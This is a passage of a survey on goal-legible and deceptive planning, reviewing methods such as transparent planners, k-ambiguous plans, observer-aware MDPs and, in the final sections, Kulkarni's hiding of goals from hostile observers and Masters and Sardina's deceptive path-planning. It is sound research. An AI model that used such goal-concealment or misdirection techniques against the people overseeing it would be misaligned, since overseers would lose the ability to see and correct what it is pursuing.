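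There are usually too many sequences to examine, so the search keeps only nodes that contain something new. This can be a fact that was not true in any earlier node, or a probability, rounded to two decimals, that the observer has not yet assigned to a goal. Among equally novel nodes, the search prioritizes those with a higher average reward. If the search finds a sequence that satisfies the stopping rule, the agent takes the first action of that sequence. Otherwise, it takes the first step towards the best node found.

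Because the search counts new probabilities as novel, it can keep action sequences in which the agent returns to a world state it has already visited, as long as the observer's beliefs take a new value there and every step on the way also brings something new. A search that tested only the world state for novelty would discard such sequences.

The slowest part is computing the observer's beliefs, which requires two plan costs for every goal at every node. MacNally and colleagues estimate these costs quickly by ignoring everything actions make false. This works reasonably well for plans that contain the observed actions but poorly for plans that must avoid them, because an agent that has done nothing has already avoided them and the estimate ignores any later action that changes this. For these plans, they instead estimate the cost of following the observed sequence up to each action in turn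 and then doing something else, and use the lowest of these costs. Most of the calculation carries over from one node to the next, and the planner took between 0.21 and 0.65 seconds on average to choose an action.

### Repeating a telling action

MacNally and colleagues illustrate the transparent planner with a robot that stacks lettered blocks into words. The robot's goal is BASH, and the other candidate is HABS. An efficient robot would first pick up H and put it on the table. That is the best start for both words, so it does not show which one the robot is building. The transparent planner instead has the robot pick up S first, which is optimal only for BASH. The robot then builds ASH on top of the B block.

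The observer is now nearly sure of the goal, but the robot isn't close to finishing. B is at the bottom of the tower and has to end up at the top, so the robot must take the tower apart before it can spell BASH. The method communicates the goal but does not guarantee that the robot will reach it. MacNally and colleagues suggest switching to an ordinary planner once the observer has confirmed the goal in some way. They set no limit on how much work the robot may have to undo at that point.

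Once ASH is complete, the robot has no telling actions left, so it takes A off again. If it assumes the observer still isn't convinced, it can put A back on S and repeat this any number of times. MacNally and colleagues compare this with the adult who keeps bumping into a closed cupboard to show a toddler what is needed.

Whether repetition helps depends on the observer. Taking A off and putting it back wastes the same effort whichever word the robot is spelling, so it shouldn't count as evidence for either word. The 2010 observer's confidence nevertheless rises because of the flaw Masters and Sardina found in its formula, and a planner that searches for high probabilities can exploit that flaw. With their corrected formula, the observer's confidence would fall. The toddler's case seems different from the robot's, since an adult who keeps failing to open a cupboard at least shows where the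 obstacle is.

### Results with three observers

MacNally and colleagues tested the planner against LAMA, a standard planner that looks only for a way to reach the goal. They ran both on 184 problems in nine domains. For each problem, they counted how many actions it took before a simulated observer's beliefs satisfied the stopping rule.

The experiments used three kinds of observer: Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 and 2010 recognisers, and one based on the landmark methods of Pereira and colleagues. The transparent planner always assumed the 2010 observer, even when the actual observer was different. The table shows the average length of the transparent planner's action sequences divided by that of LAMA's, so a figure below 1 means it conveyed the goal sooner than LAMA.

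| Domain | 2010 observer | 2009 observer | Landmark observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0.44 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Open grid | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Block words | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Ticket to Ride (board game) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Grid with obstacles | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Rover | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.78 |
| Intrusion detection | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.92 |
| Kitchen | 0.78 | 0.44 | 1.76 |
| Campus | 0.85 | 0.83 | 1.34 |

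With the observer it was designed for, the transparent planner was faster in 141 of the 184 problems, LAMA was faster in one, and they tied in the rest. The transparent planner also did well with the 2009 observer, which, like the first, evaluates actions by how they affect the cost of reaching each goal. With the landmark observer, it was faster in only 30 problems, while LAMA was faster in 56.

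The landmark observer counts how many of a goal's landmarks the agent has achieved, and it counts each one only once. Loops that persuade a cost-based observer therefore give the landmark observer no further evidence, and they delay the next landmark. The transparent planner also avoids actions shared by many candidate goals, because these reveal little to a cost-based observer, but some of them are landmarks of the true goal. LAMA uses landmarks to guide its search, so it tends to achieve them early although it doesn't model the observer.

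The difference was largest in rover and in intrusion detection, kitchen and campus, three domains that researchers had built from plan libraries. The library-based domains have few possible plans, and nearly every useful action in them is a landmark, so a planner that works directly on the task quickly reveals its goal to this observer. The exact ties on the two grids fit the earlier finding that, on open ground, a landmark observer has almost no landmarks to count before the agent arrives.

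MacNally and colleagues acknowledge that their planner overfits to cost-based observers. LAMA's results with the 2009 and 2010 observers suggest that achieving as many landmarks as possible would not work for every observer either. At least in these tests, neither way of acting worked well for all three observers.

The figures in the table count actions only until the observer's beliefs satisfy the stopping rule, not until the agent reaches its goal. In the logistics domain, the transparent planner conveyed the goal in 44% of the actions that LAMA needed, but its agent may then have had more work left than LAMA's agent. The experiment does not measure the remaining work.

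### Choosing among complete plans

Persiani and Hellström's 2021 method avoids this problem by considering only plans that reach the goal. Persiani's doctoral thesis, *Expressing and Recognizing Intentions* (2022), lists the paper as accepted at a 2021 workshop on planning and robotics.

The method has three steps:

1. A diverse planner, which looks for many different plans instead of one, produces $k$ plans for the true goal. It works by solving the problem repeatedly and each time forbidding the plans it has already found.
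2. The program translates the domain, the candidate goals and each plan into the observer's version of the domain, as the planner estimates it.
3. For each plan, the program runs a goal recogniser on the first action, then on the first two, and so on. It averages the resulting legibility scores and subtracts a penalty for the plan's length.

The program then selects the plan $\pi$ with the highest value of

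$$\text{legibility}(T(\pi)) - \gamma\,|\pi|,$$

where $T$ is the translation into the observer's version, $|\pi|$ is the number of actions and $\gamma$ sets the price of each action. The observer's version determines the legibility, while the agent's own version determines the cost.

Persiani and Hellström give the example of a robot that searches a building filled with toxic gas while a commander follows its position on a map. The robot's sensors detect obstacles that aren't on the commander's map. The robot assumes the commander thinks it can move freely and could be heading for any room, so it picks a route that stays away from the other rooms on the commander's map, even though this route crosses some real obstacles and is less efficient than the best one. A planner that measured legibility using the robot's own map might rate a detour around an obstacle as perfectly legible, when the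 commander would see an unexplained turn towards another room.

Legibility can rise or fall as a plan goes on, so a planner can't safely discard a plan because its opening looks ambiguous. Finding the most legible plan would therefore mean examining every possible plan. Persiani and Hellström instead generated up to 200 plans per problem. Even the small grid has 15 six-move plans for A and hundreds with eight moves, so the most legible plan may not be among those the program scores. However, the method works with any domain written in PDDL and needs no special search.

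### What legibility costs

Persiani and Hellström tested the method on ten problems from each of nine domains, with four candidate goals per problem. They compared the selected plan with an optimal plan for the same goal. The table gives their results for 200 plans and an observer who sees everything. "Gain" is the selected plan's legibility score and "length" is its number of actions, both relative to the optimal plan.

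| Domain | Gain, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Gain, $\gamma=0.01$ | Length, $\gamma=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks-world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Satellite | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Miconic (lifts) | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
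| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The extra length needed to make a plan more legible varies widely between domains. In the campus domain, a plan 10% longer than the optimum had a 32% higher score, while in the grid domain a plan 35% longer had a score only 3% higher. Blocks-world plans grew to more than six times the optimal length, and logistics plans to more than three times.

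The extreme lengths come from loops. Persiani and Hellström report that in blocks-world and logistics, the agent could keep raising its score by repeating certain actions. Their scoring probably encourages this because it gives every step equal weight. Any extra step at which the observer is surer than average raises the average, so a long stretch of clear actions can outweigh an ambiguous beginning without the agent revealing its goal any sooner. Weights fixed to the first few actions would remove that incentive. The observer's bias towards distant goals, described in the previous section, may also reward wasted effort in some problems.

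A length penalty limits the loops but also removes much of the benefit. With $\gamma=0.01$, logistics plans were only 17% longer than the optimum and scored 43% higher. With $\gamma=0.1$, almost every plan was as short as the optimal one, and the largest gain in any domain was 8%. On the small grid, if the score is the average probability of A for the 2010 observer, the two-move overshoot is worthwhile only when the penalty per extra move is below about 0.009, so a planner would overshoot with $\gamma=0.001$ but take the six-move plan with $\gamma=0.01$.

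Generating more plans without a penalty also made the trade-off worse. Averaged over all domains, increasing the number of plans from 50 to 200 raised the gain from 1.31 to 1.54, but it also raised plan length from 1.36 to 2.09 times the optimum. A larger set contains more legible plans, but many of them are very long.

The gains are harder to interpret than the lengths. Persiani and Hellström measure the distance from certainty with cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the true goal's probability. On the small grid with the 2010 observer, going left first instead of up raises the average probability by a factor of 1.5 but lowers the average cross-entropy by a factor of 7.7. A gain of 2.44 therefore doesn't mean that the observer's probability for the true goal was 2.44 times as high. The paper also doesn't explain how it turns cross-entropy, which falls as a plan becomes more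 legible, into a score that rises.

The gains with a penalty may also understate the improvement in legibility. In blocks-world, a penalty of 0.001 left the average length at 6.24 times the optimum but reduced the gain from 2.44 to 1.87. If the program chose the same plans, their legibility can't have changed, so the reported scores probably already have the penalty subtracted. The small gains at $\gamma=0.1$ therefore don't prove that legibility in these domains can improve only slightly without lengthening the plan. Measuring that would require comparing the most legible optimal plan with a typical optimal plan, which the experiments did not do.

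Persiani summarises the experiments as showing that a longer plan could always increase legibility. Intrusion detection is an exception when the observer sees every action, since the selected plans there were no longer and no more legible than the optimal ones. Yet in a domain also called intrusion detection, MacNally and colleagues' planner conveyed its goal in 23% fewer actions than LAMA. Both results can be right, because how much legibility a domain allows depends partly on how it is measured. MacNally and colleagues measured how soon the true goal took a clear lead, allowed the agent to stop short of the goal, and compared their planner with LAMA, which doesn't guarantee optimal plans. Persiani and Hellström averaged legibility over complete plans and compared them with optimal ones.

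### Which gains survive a wrong observer model

In Persiani and Hellström's experiments, the program that chose the plan and the program that judged it used the same observer model. They tried observers who miss some actions, but the planner always accounted for this. Their results therefore don't show what happens when the planner is wrong about the observer. MacNally and colleagues' landmark test covers that case, and the loss was severe.

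In the grid, legibility that requires no extra steps seems less fragile than legibility that requires a longer plan. The table gives the average probability that each of the four observers from the previous section assigns to goal A over each plan, with the same settings.

| Plan for A | Moves | 2009 observer | 2010 observer | Cost-ratio observer | Corrected observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up 4, left 2 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
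| left 2, up 4 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| left 3, up 4, right 1 | 8 | rejects both goals after move 3 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Going left first makes the goal clearer to all four observers and adds no moves, because every cost-based observer treats a move towards A and away from B as evidence for A. Overshooting adds two moves and helps only with the 2010 observer, because the observers interpret wasted moves differently. A planner that overshot because it wrongly assumed the 2010 observer would make its plan longer and its goal less clear.

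One small grid can't establish a general rule, and the landmark observer would treat all three plans alike until the agent arrived. Still, when little is known about the observer, a planner could reasonably start with the most legible of the shortest plans, and choose a longer, more legible one only if there is good evidence of how the observer interprets inefficient behaviour.

### Giving the observer a key

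A planner doesn't have to guess how the observer reasons if the agent moves between fixed places. *A Network Flow Interpretation of Robust Goal Legibility in Path Finding* (Bernardini, Fagnani and colleagues, 2022) describes how to plan one path to each destination so that the paths overlap as little as possible. An extended version, *Optimizing pathfinding for goal legibility and recognition in cooperative partially observable environments* (Bernardini, Fagnani and colleagues, 2024), also covers observers that can't see every move. The observer receives a table that matches stretches of path to destinations and only has to look up what it sees.

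The measure of legibility here is the number of moves the observer must see to be certain of the destination, even if it starts watching halfway through. On the small grid, the planner could assign "left 2, up 4" to A and "right 2, up 4" to B. The paths share no move, so seeing any one move is enough. If both paths began with four moves up, an observer watching from the start would need to see five.

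Bernardini and colleagues limit the total cost of the paths with a budget instead of subtracting a penalty. They turn the problem into a minimum-cost flow problem, which fast algorithms can solve, and can calculate the fewest observations needed to recognize the goal under each budget. In their tests on 30-by-30 grids, a larger budget led to earlier recognition, but the layout limits how early recognition can come. A cell has at most four exits, so with five destinations at least two paths must begin with the same move.

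The table removes the risk of a wrong observer model only if the agents keep to the agreed paths and the observer has the table. An observer without it would have to learn the paths by watching many journeys. The method also applies only to finding paths, and Bernardini and colleagues leave extending it to general planning tasks, such as stacking blocks, for future work.

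## What changes when the observer misses actions or outcomes are uncertain?

The planners in the previous section mostly assume that the observer sees every action and that every action works. When the observer sees less, two different plans can look identical, and the agent can take this into account when choosing between them. When actions can fail, the agent can't commit to a fixed sequence and needs a rule for what to do after each outcome.

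### Signals that several actions share

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, model an observer who knows the domain and the candidate goals but doesn't see the agent's actions directly. Each action, together with the state it leads to, emits one signal, and several actions can emit the same signal. They call this setting "controlled observability" because the agent knows which signals its actions will emit and can use that knowledge when planning.

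The order of actions can change how much an observer learns. In the version published a year later under the same title, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) describe a port where an observer learns that a crate has gone onto a ship, or that new cargo has arrived, but not which crates. Suppose the port holds only a red crate at first. If the agent loads it and then takes in new cargo, the observer knows which crate is on the ship. If the agent takes in the new cargo first, the plan has the same cost, but the observer can't tell which crate was loaded.

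The observer keeps a belief state, which here is the set of all world states that fit the signals so far. When a new signal $o$ arrives, the observer takes each state in the current set $b$, tries every action that is possible there, and keeps the results that would have emitted $o$:

$$b' = \{\, s' \;:\; s' \text{ results from some action } a \text{ in some } s \in b, \text{ and } O(a,s') = o \,\}$$

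The 2018 version illustrates this with a robot that stacks blocks. Sensors on the table and the gripper show whether the robot is lifting or releasing a block, and whether that block is coming from or going to the table or another block. They don't show which block is being moved, so there are only four signals. In one example, four blocks start in a single tower on the table, in the order B, C, A, D from top to bottom. The true goal is to have A on B, and the other candidate goals are B on C and D on C.

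The table follows the shortest plan, which takes six actions, and then adds two more. It assumes that the observer knows the starting tower.

| Step | Action | Signal | Possible states | Candidate goals that hold in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 1 | B on C |
| 1 | lift B off C | lift from block | 1 | none |
| 2 | put B on the table | release on table | 1 | none |
| 3 | lift C off A | lift from block | 1 | none |
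| 4 | put C on the table | release on table | 1 | none |
| 5 | lift A off D | lift from block | 1 | none |
| 6 | put A on B | release on block | 3 | A on B |
| 7 | lift C from the table | lift from table | 6 | A on B |
| 8 | put C on D | release on block | 12 | all three |

For the first five steps, only one action fits each signal, so the observer knows exactly what happened. At step 6, the robot could have put A on B, C or D, which makes three possible states. From each of these, it could next lift either of two blocks from the table, which makes six. It could then put the lifted block on either of two others, which makes 12.

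An agent may also be able to change what the observer notices. Kulkarni and colleagues programmed a physical robot to add sugar to a cup while a person tried to tell whether it was sugar or salt. To hide the ingredient, the robot first asked the person to stir. In the model, a distracted person notices only that the robot picks up some container. To reveal the ingredient, the robot asked the person to pass the sugar.

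### Counting the goals that remain

A plan is *j-legible* if it reaches the true goal and leaves at most $j$ candidate goals possible at the end. It is *k-ambiguous* if it reaches the true goal and leaves at least $k$ possible. A goal counts as possible if it holds in at least one state of the observer's final belief $b_n$:

$$N(\pi) = \big|\{\,G : G \text{ holds in some } s \in b_n\,\}\big|, \qquad N(\pi)\le j \;\text{ (legible)}, \qquad N(\pi)\ge k \;\text{ (ambiguous)}$$

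In the table, the six-action plan is 1-legible, and the eight-action plan is 3-ambiguous.

The planner searches forwards from the start and prefers nodes with a low estimated distance $h$. For an ambiguous plan, it adds two estimates, the distance from the agent's actual state $s$ to the true goal and the distance from the observer's belief $b$ to the $k-1$ decoy goals:

$$h = h_{\text{true}}(s) + h_{k-1 \text{ decoys}}(b)$$

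For a legible plan, it also subtracts the distance to the $n-j$ goals that it wants to rule out, where $n$ is the number of candidates:

$$h = h_{\text{true}}(s) + h_{j-1 \text{ others}}(b) - h_{n-j \text{ excluded}}(b)$$

The search is therefore drawn towards belief states that contain some goals and away from those that contain others.

The worked example shows that this guidance can be poor. For $k=3$, the planner returned a 12-action plan. It contains the eight actions in the table, but between steps 6 and 7 it also lifts C and D in turn and puts each back. These four extra actions hide nothing, because they leave the observer with the same three possible states as before. For $j=2$, the planner returned an eight-action plan that builds a tower with A on B and B on C, which leaves both of those goals possible. The shortest plan has six actions and leaves only the true goal possible. The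 likely cause is the middle term of the formula, which pulls the search towards $j-1$ other goals even though a legible plan need not keep them possible.

The same framework covers an observer who already knows the goal. The agent can then hide its actions by emitting signals that fit several very different plans, or clarify them by emitting signals that fit only similar plans.

### Why the problem is so hard

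Deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete. This means a program can decide it using memory exponential in the length of the problem description, and the problem is as hard as any other that can be decided within such a memory limit. With $m$ true-or-false facts, there are up to $2^m$ world states. A belief is a set of states, so there are up to $2^{2^m}$ beliefs, and a plan may have to pass through a great many of them.

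The program doesn't have to store the whole plan. If it could guess the right action at each step, it would need to store only the current belief and a step counter, about $2^m$ bits each. By Savitch's theorem (1970), a program that cannot guess needs at most about the square of that memory, which is still exponential.

To show that the problem is no easier than this, Kulkarni and colleagues start from a problem already known to be EXPSPACE-complete, that of finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal from every possible starting state without any feedback. They make that goal the true one, make its opposite the only other candidate, and let the observer see nothing. A 1-legible plan must then leave no possible state in which the goal fails, so it works from every starting state.

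These are worst-case results, and the planner often avoids the full search. At first, it treats two paths to the same world state as duplicates and keeps only one, although the observer's belief may differ between them. If that fails, it also compares one other state from the belief, then two, and so on. In the 2019 tests, the first setting was enough for most of the problems the planner solved.

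### What the tests found

The 2018 tests used 15 blocks-world problems, 10 storage problems (moving crates with a hoist) and 10 gripper problems (carrying objects between rooms). Ambiguous plans had to keep all five candidate goals possible, and legible plans could leave at most three possible. The 2019 tests used 50 problems in each of three domains, with $k=3$ and $j=2$, and also measured the optimal plan. The table gives average running times and plan lengths.

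| Test | Ambiguous, seconds | Ambiguous, actions | Legible, seconds | Legible, actions | Optimal, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks-world, 2018 | 32 | 9.33 | 204 | 6.90 | not given |
| Storage, 2018 | 38 | 7.83 | 14 | 5.27 | not given |
| Gripper, 2018 | 56 | 6.88 | 383 | 6.75 | not given |
| Blocks-world, 2019 | 197 | 12.33 | 214 | 12.40 | 9.60 |
| Logistics, 2019 | 206 | 28.63 | 248 | 27.25 | 23.74 |
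| Driverlog (deliveries), 2019 | 145 | 14.33 | 186 | 13.50 | 11.16 |

In the 2018 experiments, ambiguous plans were longer than legible ones in all three domains, though barely so in gripper. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the difference to "time-wasting" actions. In the 2019 experiments, the two kinds of plan were about equally long in blocks-world. Ambiguous plans were 21% to 28% longer than optimal ones, and legible plans were 15% to 29% longer. Some of that extra length probably comes from the greedy search, which doesn't look for the shortest suitable plan.

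The 2018 planner found no legible plan for 3 of the 15 blocks-world problems and 1 of the 10 gripper problems. The paper calls these unsolvable, but the program ran only the first search setting, so a fuller search might have solved some of them. The 2019 planner reached the 20-minute limit on 8 blocks-world, 11 logistics and 6 driverlog problems, which the averages exclude. An ordinary planner took an average of 1 to 8 seconds to find an optimal plan.

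### What the count leaves out

The observer in this framework receives the signals only after the agent has finished, and whether a plan is legible or ambiguous depends only on the observer's final belief. A plan can therefore be 1-legible without revealing its goal early. On the small grid from the first section, an observer who sees every move always knows which cell the agent is in, so every plan for A ends with only A possible. Every such plan is 1-legible, even the one that goes up four times first. No plan on that grid can be 2-ambiguous for this observer, so an agent can hide its goal only until it gets there.

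The framework also has no probabilities, so a goal that barely fits the signals counts as much as one that fits them perfectly. In the blocks example, an efficient robot whose goal was D on C could emit exactly these eight signals. A robot whose goal was A on B would have wasted two actions, and one whose goal was B on C would have wasted all eight, since B started on C. Suppose an observer gives each goal a weight of $e^{-w}$, where $w$ is the number of actions wasted under that goal. D on C then has a probability of 0.88, A on B has 0.12, and B on C has almost none. Although the plan is 3-ambiguous, it would mislead this observer into favoring D on C.

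A hostile observer could also learn something by running the planner with each goal in turn and checking which run emits the signals it observed. The 2019 version guards against this. The planner picks $k$ goals that include the true one, chooses one of them at random, and finds a sequence of signals as if that were its goal. It then looks for a plan that emits the same signals but reaches the true goal. Signals designed for D on C may therefore mean only that the planner drew that goal at random. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that even an observer with unlimited computing power can identify the true goal with probability at most $1/k$. This bound requires the $k$ goals to be equally likely beforehand.

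### A friendly observer and a hostile one

An agent may want a teammate to recognise its goal while an opponent does not. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) extends the framework to this case. The extension works only if the two observers have different sensors and the agent knows what each can detect. Observers with identical sensors and the same initial belief would end up with the same belief.

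The longer version of the paper, by Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), describes two factories with two packages each and a truck that delivers two of the four. The hostile observer can't tell the packages apart, but the friendly one has a barcode database that shows which factory each package came from. If the truck takes both packages from the same factory, the friendly observer knows exactly which two they are, while the hostile one still has six possible pairs. If the truck takes one from each factory, the friendly observer still has four possible pairs.

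The agent scores a plan by the goal difference

$$GD(\pi) = \frac{N_{\text{hostile}} - N_{\text{friendly}}}{n-1},$$

where each $N$ is the number of goals that the observer still considers possible at the end. The best score is 1.

A perfect score is possible on the small grid with the sensors that Kulkarni and colleagues used in their own grid tests. The hostile observer learns only whether each move is sideways or vertical. Every plan for A has a mirror image that leads to B and emits the same signals, so this observer can never rule out B. The friendly observer learns only whether each move is in the group "up or right" or the group "down or left". Moves in the first group raise $x+y$ by 1 and moves in the second lower it by 1, so this observer always knows the sum. The sum is 2 at A and 6 at B, so the friendly observer can rule out B at the end of any plan for A. If the hostile observer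 could tell left from right, however, it could work out the goal too.

Kulkarni and colleagues use two methods to find such plans. The first encodes the problem as an integer program, a set of linear conditions on whole-number variables, and finds the plan with the largest goal difference for a fixed number of steps. The second adapts the earlier heuristic search and accepts any plan that leaves the hostile observer with at least $k$ goals and the friendly one with at most $j$. They tested 30 problems in each of six domains. In the three small domains, the integer program achieved larger goal differences than the heuristic search but took longer. It could not handle the other three, blocks-world, logistics and driverlog.

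In those three larger domains, the search achieved average goal differences of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.36. With five candidate goals, the hostile observer was left with only about 1 to 1.4 more possible goals than the friendly one. Planners that considered only one of the observers did worse. The friendly observer also received the more informative signals in these domains, on the grounds that an agent could equip its allies in advance, so the results don't show what is possible when the opponent has the better sensors.

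### When outcomes are uncertain

A Markov decision process describes a task in which actions have uncertain outcomes. For each action in each state, it gives a reward and the probability of each next state. Its solution is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) extends this to an observer-aware Markov decision process, in which the reward $R(s,a,b)$ depends on the observer's belief $b$ as well as the state $s$ and action $a$. The belief assigns a probability to each possible type of agent. A type is usually a goal but can also be an ability.

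In most of their examples, the observer updates the belief after every action with a rule from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's 2009 model of how people infer goals:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \;\propto\; b_t(\theta)\,\hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t,\theta)\,\hat T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t,\theta), \qquad \hat\pi(a \mid s,\theta) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a \mid \theta)}$$

Here $\theta$ is a type, $\hat T$ is the probability of the outcome, and $Q^*$ is the total reward an agent of that type could expect if it took action $a$ and then acted as well as possible. The observer assumes that the agent usually chooses good actions for its type but sometimes makes mistakes.

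This observer judges each action separately instead of comparing the costs of whole plans. On the small grid, with $\beta=1$, a cost of 1 per move and all four moves always available, A's probability is 0.88 after one move left. If the agent then steps back and moves left again, the probability falls to 0.5 and returns to 0.88, whereas the 2010 observer becomes more confident after such a loop.

The reward determines the behaviour. For legibility, Miura and Zilberstein, like MacNally and colleagues, reward each belief by how close it is to certainty about the true goal. In one example, a robot wants to spell ARMS with blocks, the alternative is RAMS, and a block it puts down falls onto the table with probability 0.1. The efficient first move suits both words, as in the earlier BASH example, so the legible policy stacks R on A instead, which makes RAMS harder to reach.

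Too much signalling can make the agent look aimless. Miura and Zilberstein add another possible type of agent, one that acts at random, and penalise any belief by the observer that the agent is of this type. In a maze where the legible policy detours away from the wrong goal, combining this penalty with the legibility reward makes the detour smaller. A similar combination stops a robot from repeatedly lifting an awkward block to show that it can.

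Miura and Zilberstein's model assumes that the observer is passive, sees every state and action, and reasons in a way the agent knows. Even so, deciding whether some policy reaches a given total reward within a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, provided the observer uses Bayes' rule and the reward is not too hard to compute. PSPACE problems need memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem description, so PSPACE is formally an easier class than EXPSPACE. But this result is hard to compare with Kulkarni and colleagues' EXPSPACE result, because Miura and Zilberstein's problem description lists every state and the number of steps can't be too large relative to that list, while Kulkarni and colleagues describe states compactly through facts and set no limit on the length of a plan.

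In Miura and Zilberstein's tests, an exact search could not solve some maze and driving problems within an hour and 2 GB of memory. A sampling method found policies with higher rewards than the efficient policy in every problem except one, where the efficient policy was already the best. In the driving example, the car signals to a pedestrian that it has detected them by braking immediately and stopping completely. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) later presented approximate methods with theoretical guarantees.

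### Choosing when to be seen

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* drops the assumption that the observer sees everything. The agent knows what the observer has seen. The hidden quantity the observer tries to infer may change over time, for instance if the agent switches goals. The problem remains PSPACE-complete under similar conditions.

The experiments use mazes in which the observer sees the agent only in certain cells. The reward is a small penalty for each move plus a penalty at every step for the observer's uncertainty about the goal. The table compares the observer-aware policy with one that takes the quickest route. Total rewards closer to zero are better.

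| Legibility problem | Total, observer-aware | Total, quickest route | Movement penalty, observer-aware | Movement penalty, quickest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left goal | -3.59 | -4.12 | -0.15 | -0.13 |
| Middle goal | -3.10 | -3.56 | -0.18 | -0.11 |
| Observer detects the agent half the time | -3.02 | -3.26 | -0.10 | -0.08 |

The improvement over the quickest route is 13% in the first two problems and 7% in the third. The paper emphasises a larger gain over a different baseline, which scored between -4.32 and -7.59. The quickest route seems the fairer comparison because the other baseline is designed to choose poor actions occasionally.

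To reveal the left goal, the agent walks to the leftmost visible cell and returns to it several times before continuing. Each appearance makes the observer more confident, and an early gain in confidence reduces the penalty at every later step. When the remaining route is short, the agent doesn't go back and forth. According to the published summary, the agent also avoids a cell that would make the middle goal seem more likely. When the observer detects the agent only half the time, the agent takes a longer route with more visible cells.

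In one experiment on predictability, the reward depended only on whether the observer could predict the agent's next action. The agent never reached its goal. Instead, it stayed in a hidden corner and kept choosing "down", which the observer predicted correctly while believing that the agent was somewhere else. Adding a penalty for each move solved the problem.

### Legible leaders in teams

Revealing a goal is useful in a team only if it helps the others enough to make up for any detours. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* tested this with pairs of simulated agents. A leader knew the order in which the pair had to complete a list of targets, and a follower had to infer each target from the leader's actions. The follower always acted efficiently, while the leader either acted efficiently or maximised a legibility score, which is the probability of the leader's current target given only its present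 state and action.

In the first task, the pair collected six food items on a grid, and both agents had to be present to pick up each one. The researchers ran 250 simulations with each kind of leader on each of seven grid sizes. Pairs with a legible leader finished significantly sooner on five of the seven. On the 5-by-5 and 8-by-8 grids, the difference was about one step (38 versus 39, and 54 versus 55). Followers of a legible leader identified each item half a step to one step sooner on grids up to 8 by 8, and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on larger ones. The paper reports this second improvement as significant for every size, but the p-value for the smallest grid is 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

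In the second task, two hunters had to catch seven prey that ran away from them. The benefit now shrank as the grid grew.

| Grid | Steps to catch all prey, legible leader | Steps to catch all prey, efficient leader | Did the follower identify the next prey sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | about 90 | about 113 | yes |
| 15 by 15 | about 135 | about 135 | yes |
| 20 by 20 | about 315 | about 315 | no |

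On the middle grid, the follower recognised the target sooner, but the team was no faster. The researchers suggest that an efficient leader gives the prey less time to cluster because it pursues them directly, which offsets the advantage of clearer signals. In the first task, the food doesn't move, so a detour only adds steps. The followers in both tasks were programs that inferred goals with Bayes' rule, and people may not benefit in the same way.

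## How does a planner hide its goal from an observer who sees every action?

An observer who sees every action always learns the agent's goal in the end. The agent can only delay this, by taking a route that fits several goals or one that seems to lead to a different goal. The *k*-ambiguous plans of Kulkarni and colleagues rely on the observer missing some actions, in which case it may never learn which goal the agent reached.

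### Hiding the true goal or showing a false one

Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), give the example of a convoy taking an important passenger to one of five destinations while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. If the route is ambiguous, the observer can only guess where to send the assassin, and may guess correctly. If the route is misleading, the observer sends the assassin to the wrong place. Masters and Sardina call hiding the true goal "dissimulation" and showing a false one "simulation", terms they take from a general theory of deception.

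A step is truthful if it leaves the true goal more probable than every other candidate, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. The last deceptive point of a path is the last position at which the true goal is not the single most probable candidate. After that point, the observer ranks the true goal first until the agent arrives.

Counting steps is a poor way to measure how late this point comes, because an agent can circle a false goal for hours without getting any closer to its own. Masters and Sardina instead measure how much of the journey the agent has really completed. If $c(x,y)$ is the cost of the cheapest route from $x$ to $y$, an agent that started at $S$ and is now at $n$ has completed

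$$c(S,G)-c(n,G)$$

of its journey to $G$. On the grid from the first section, the last deceptive point of "up 4, left 2" is (0,4), where the agent has completed 4 of the 6 moves to A. The last deceptive point of "left 2, up 4" is the start.

The observer in this analysis is a simplified version of Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 recogniser. It ranks goals by $c(n,G)-c(S,G)$, with the lowest value marking the most probable goal. The cost of the route so far is the same for every goal, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A planner can therefore work out the ranking for every position on the map before the agent sets off.

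### How close the agent can get

Near its goal, the agent can no longer hide. Masters and Sardina derive a formula for how near, using three costs: $a$ from the start to the true goal, $b$ from the start to a rival goal, and $c$ from the true goal to the rival. Take a position on the cheapest route between the two goals, at cost $r$ from the true goal and therefore $c-r$ from the rival. The goals tie there if

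$$r-a=(c-r)-b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{c+a-b}{2}.$$

No position at a cost below $r$ from the true goal can produce a tie. Suppose the agent is at such a position, at cost $x$ from the true goal. Its cost to the rival must be at least $c-x$, since otherwise the route from the true goal to the rival through the agent's position would cost less than $c$. The rival's value is then at least $c-x-b$, which is more than the true goal's value of $x-a$, so the true goal is ahead. This argument assumes that travel between two places costs the same in both directions.

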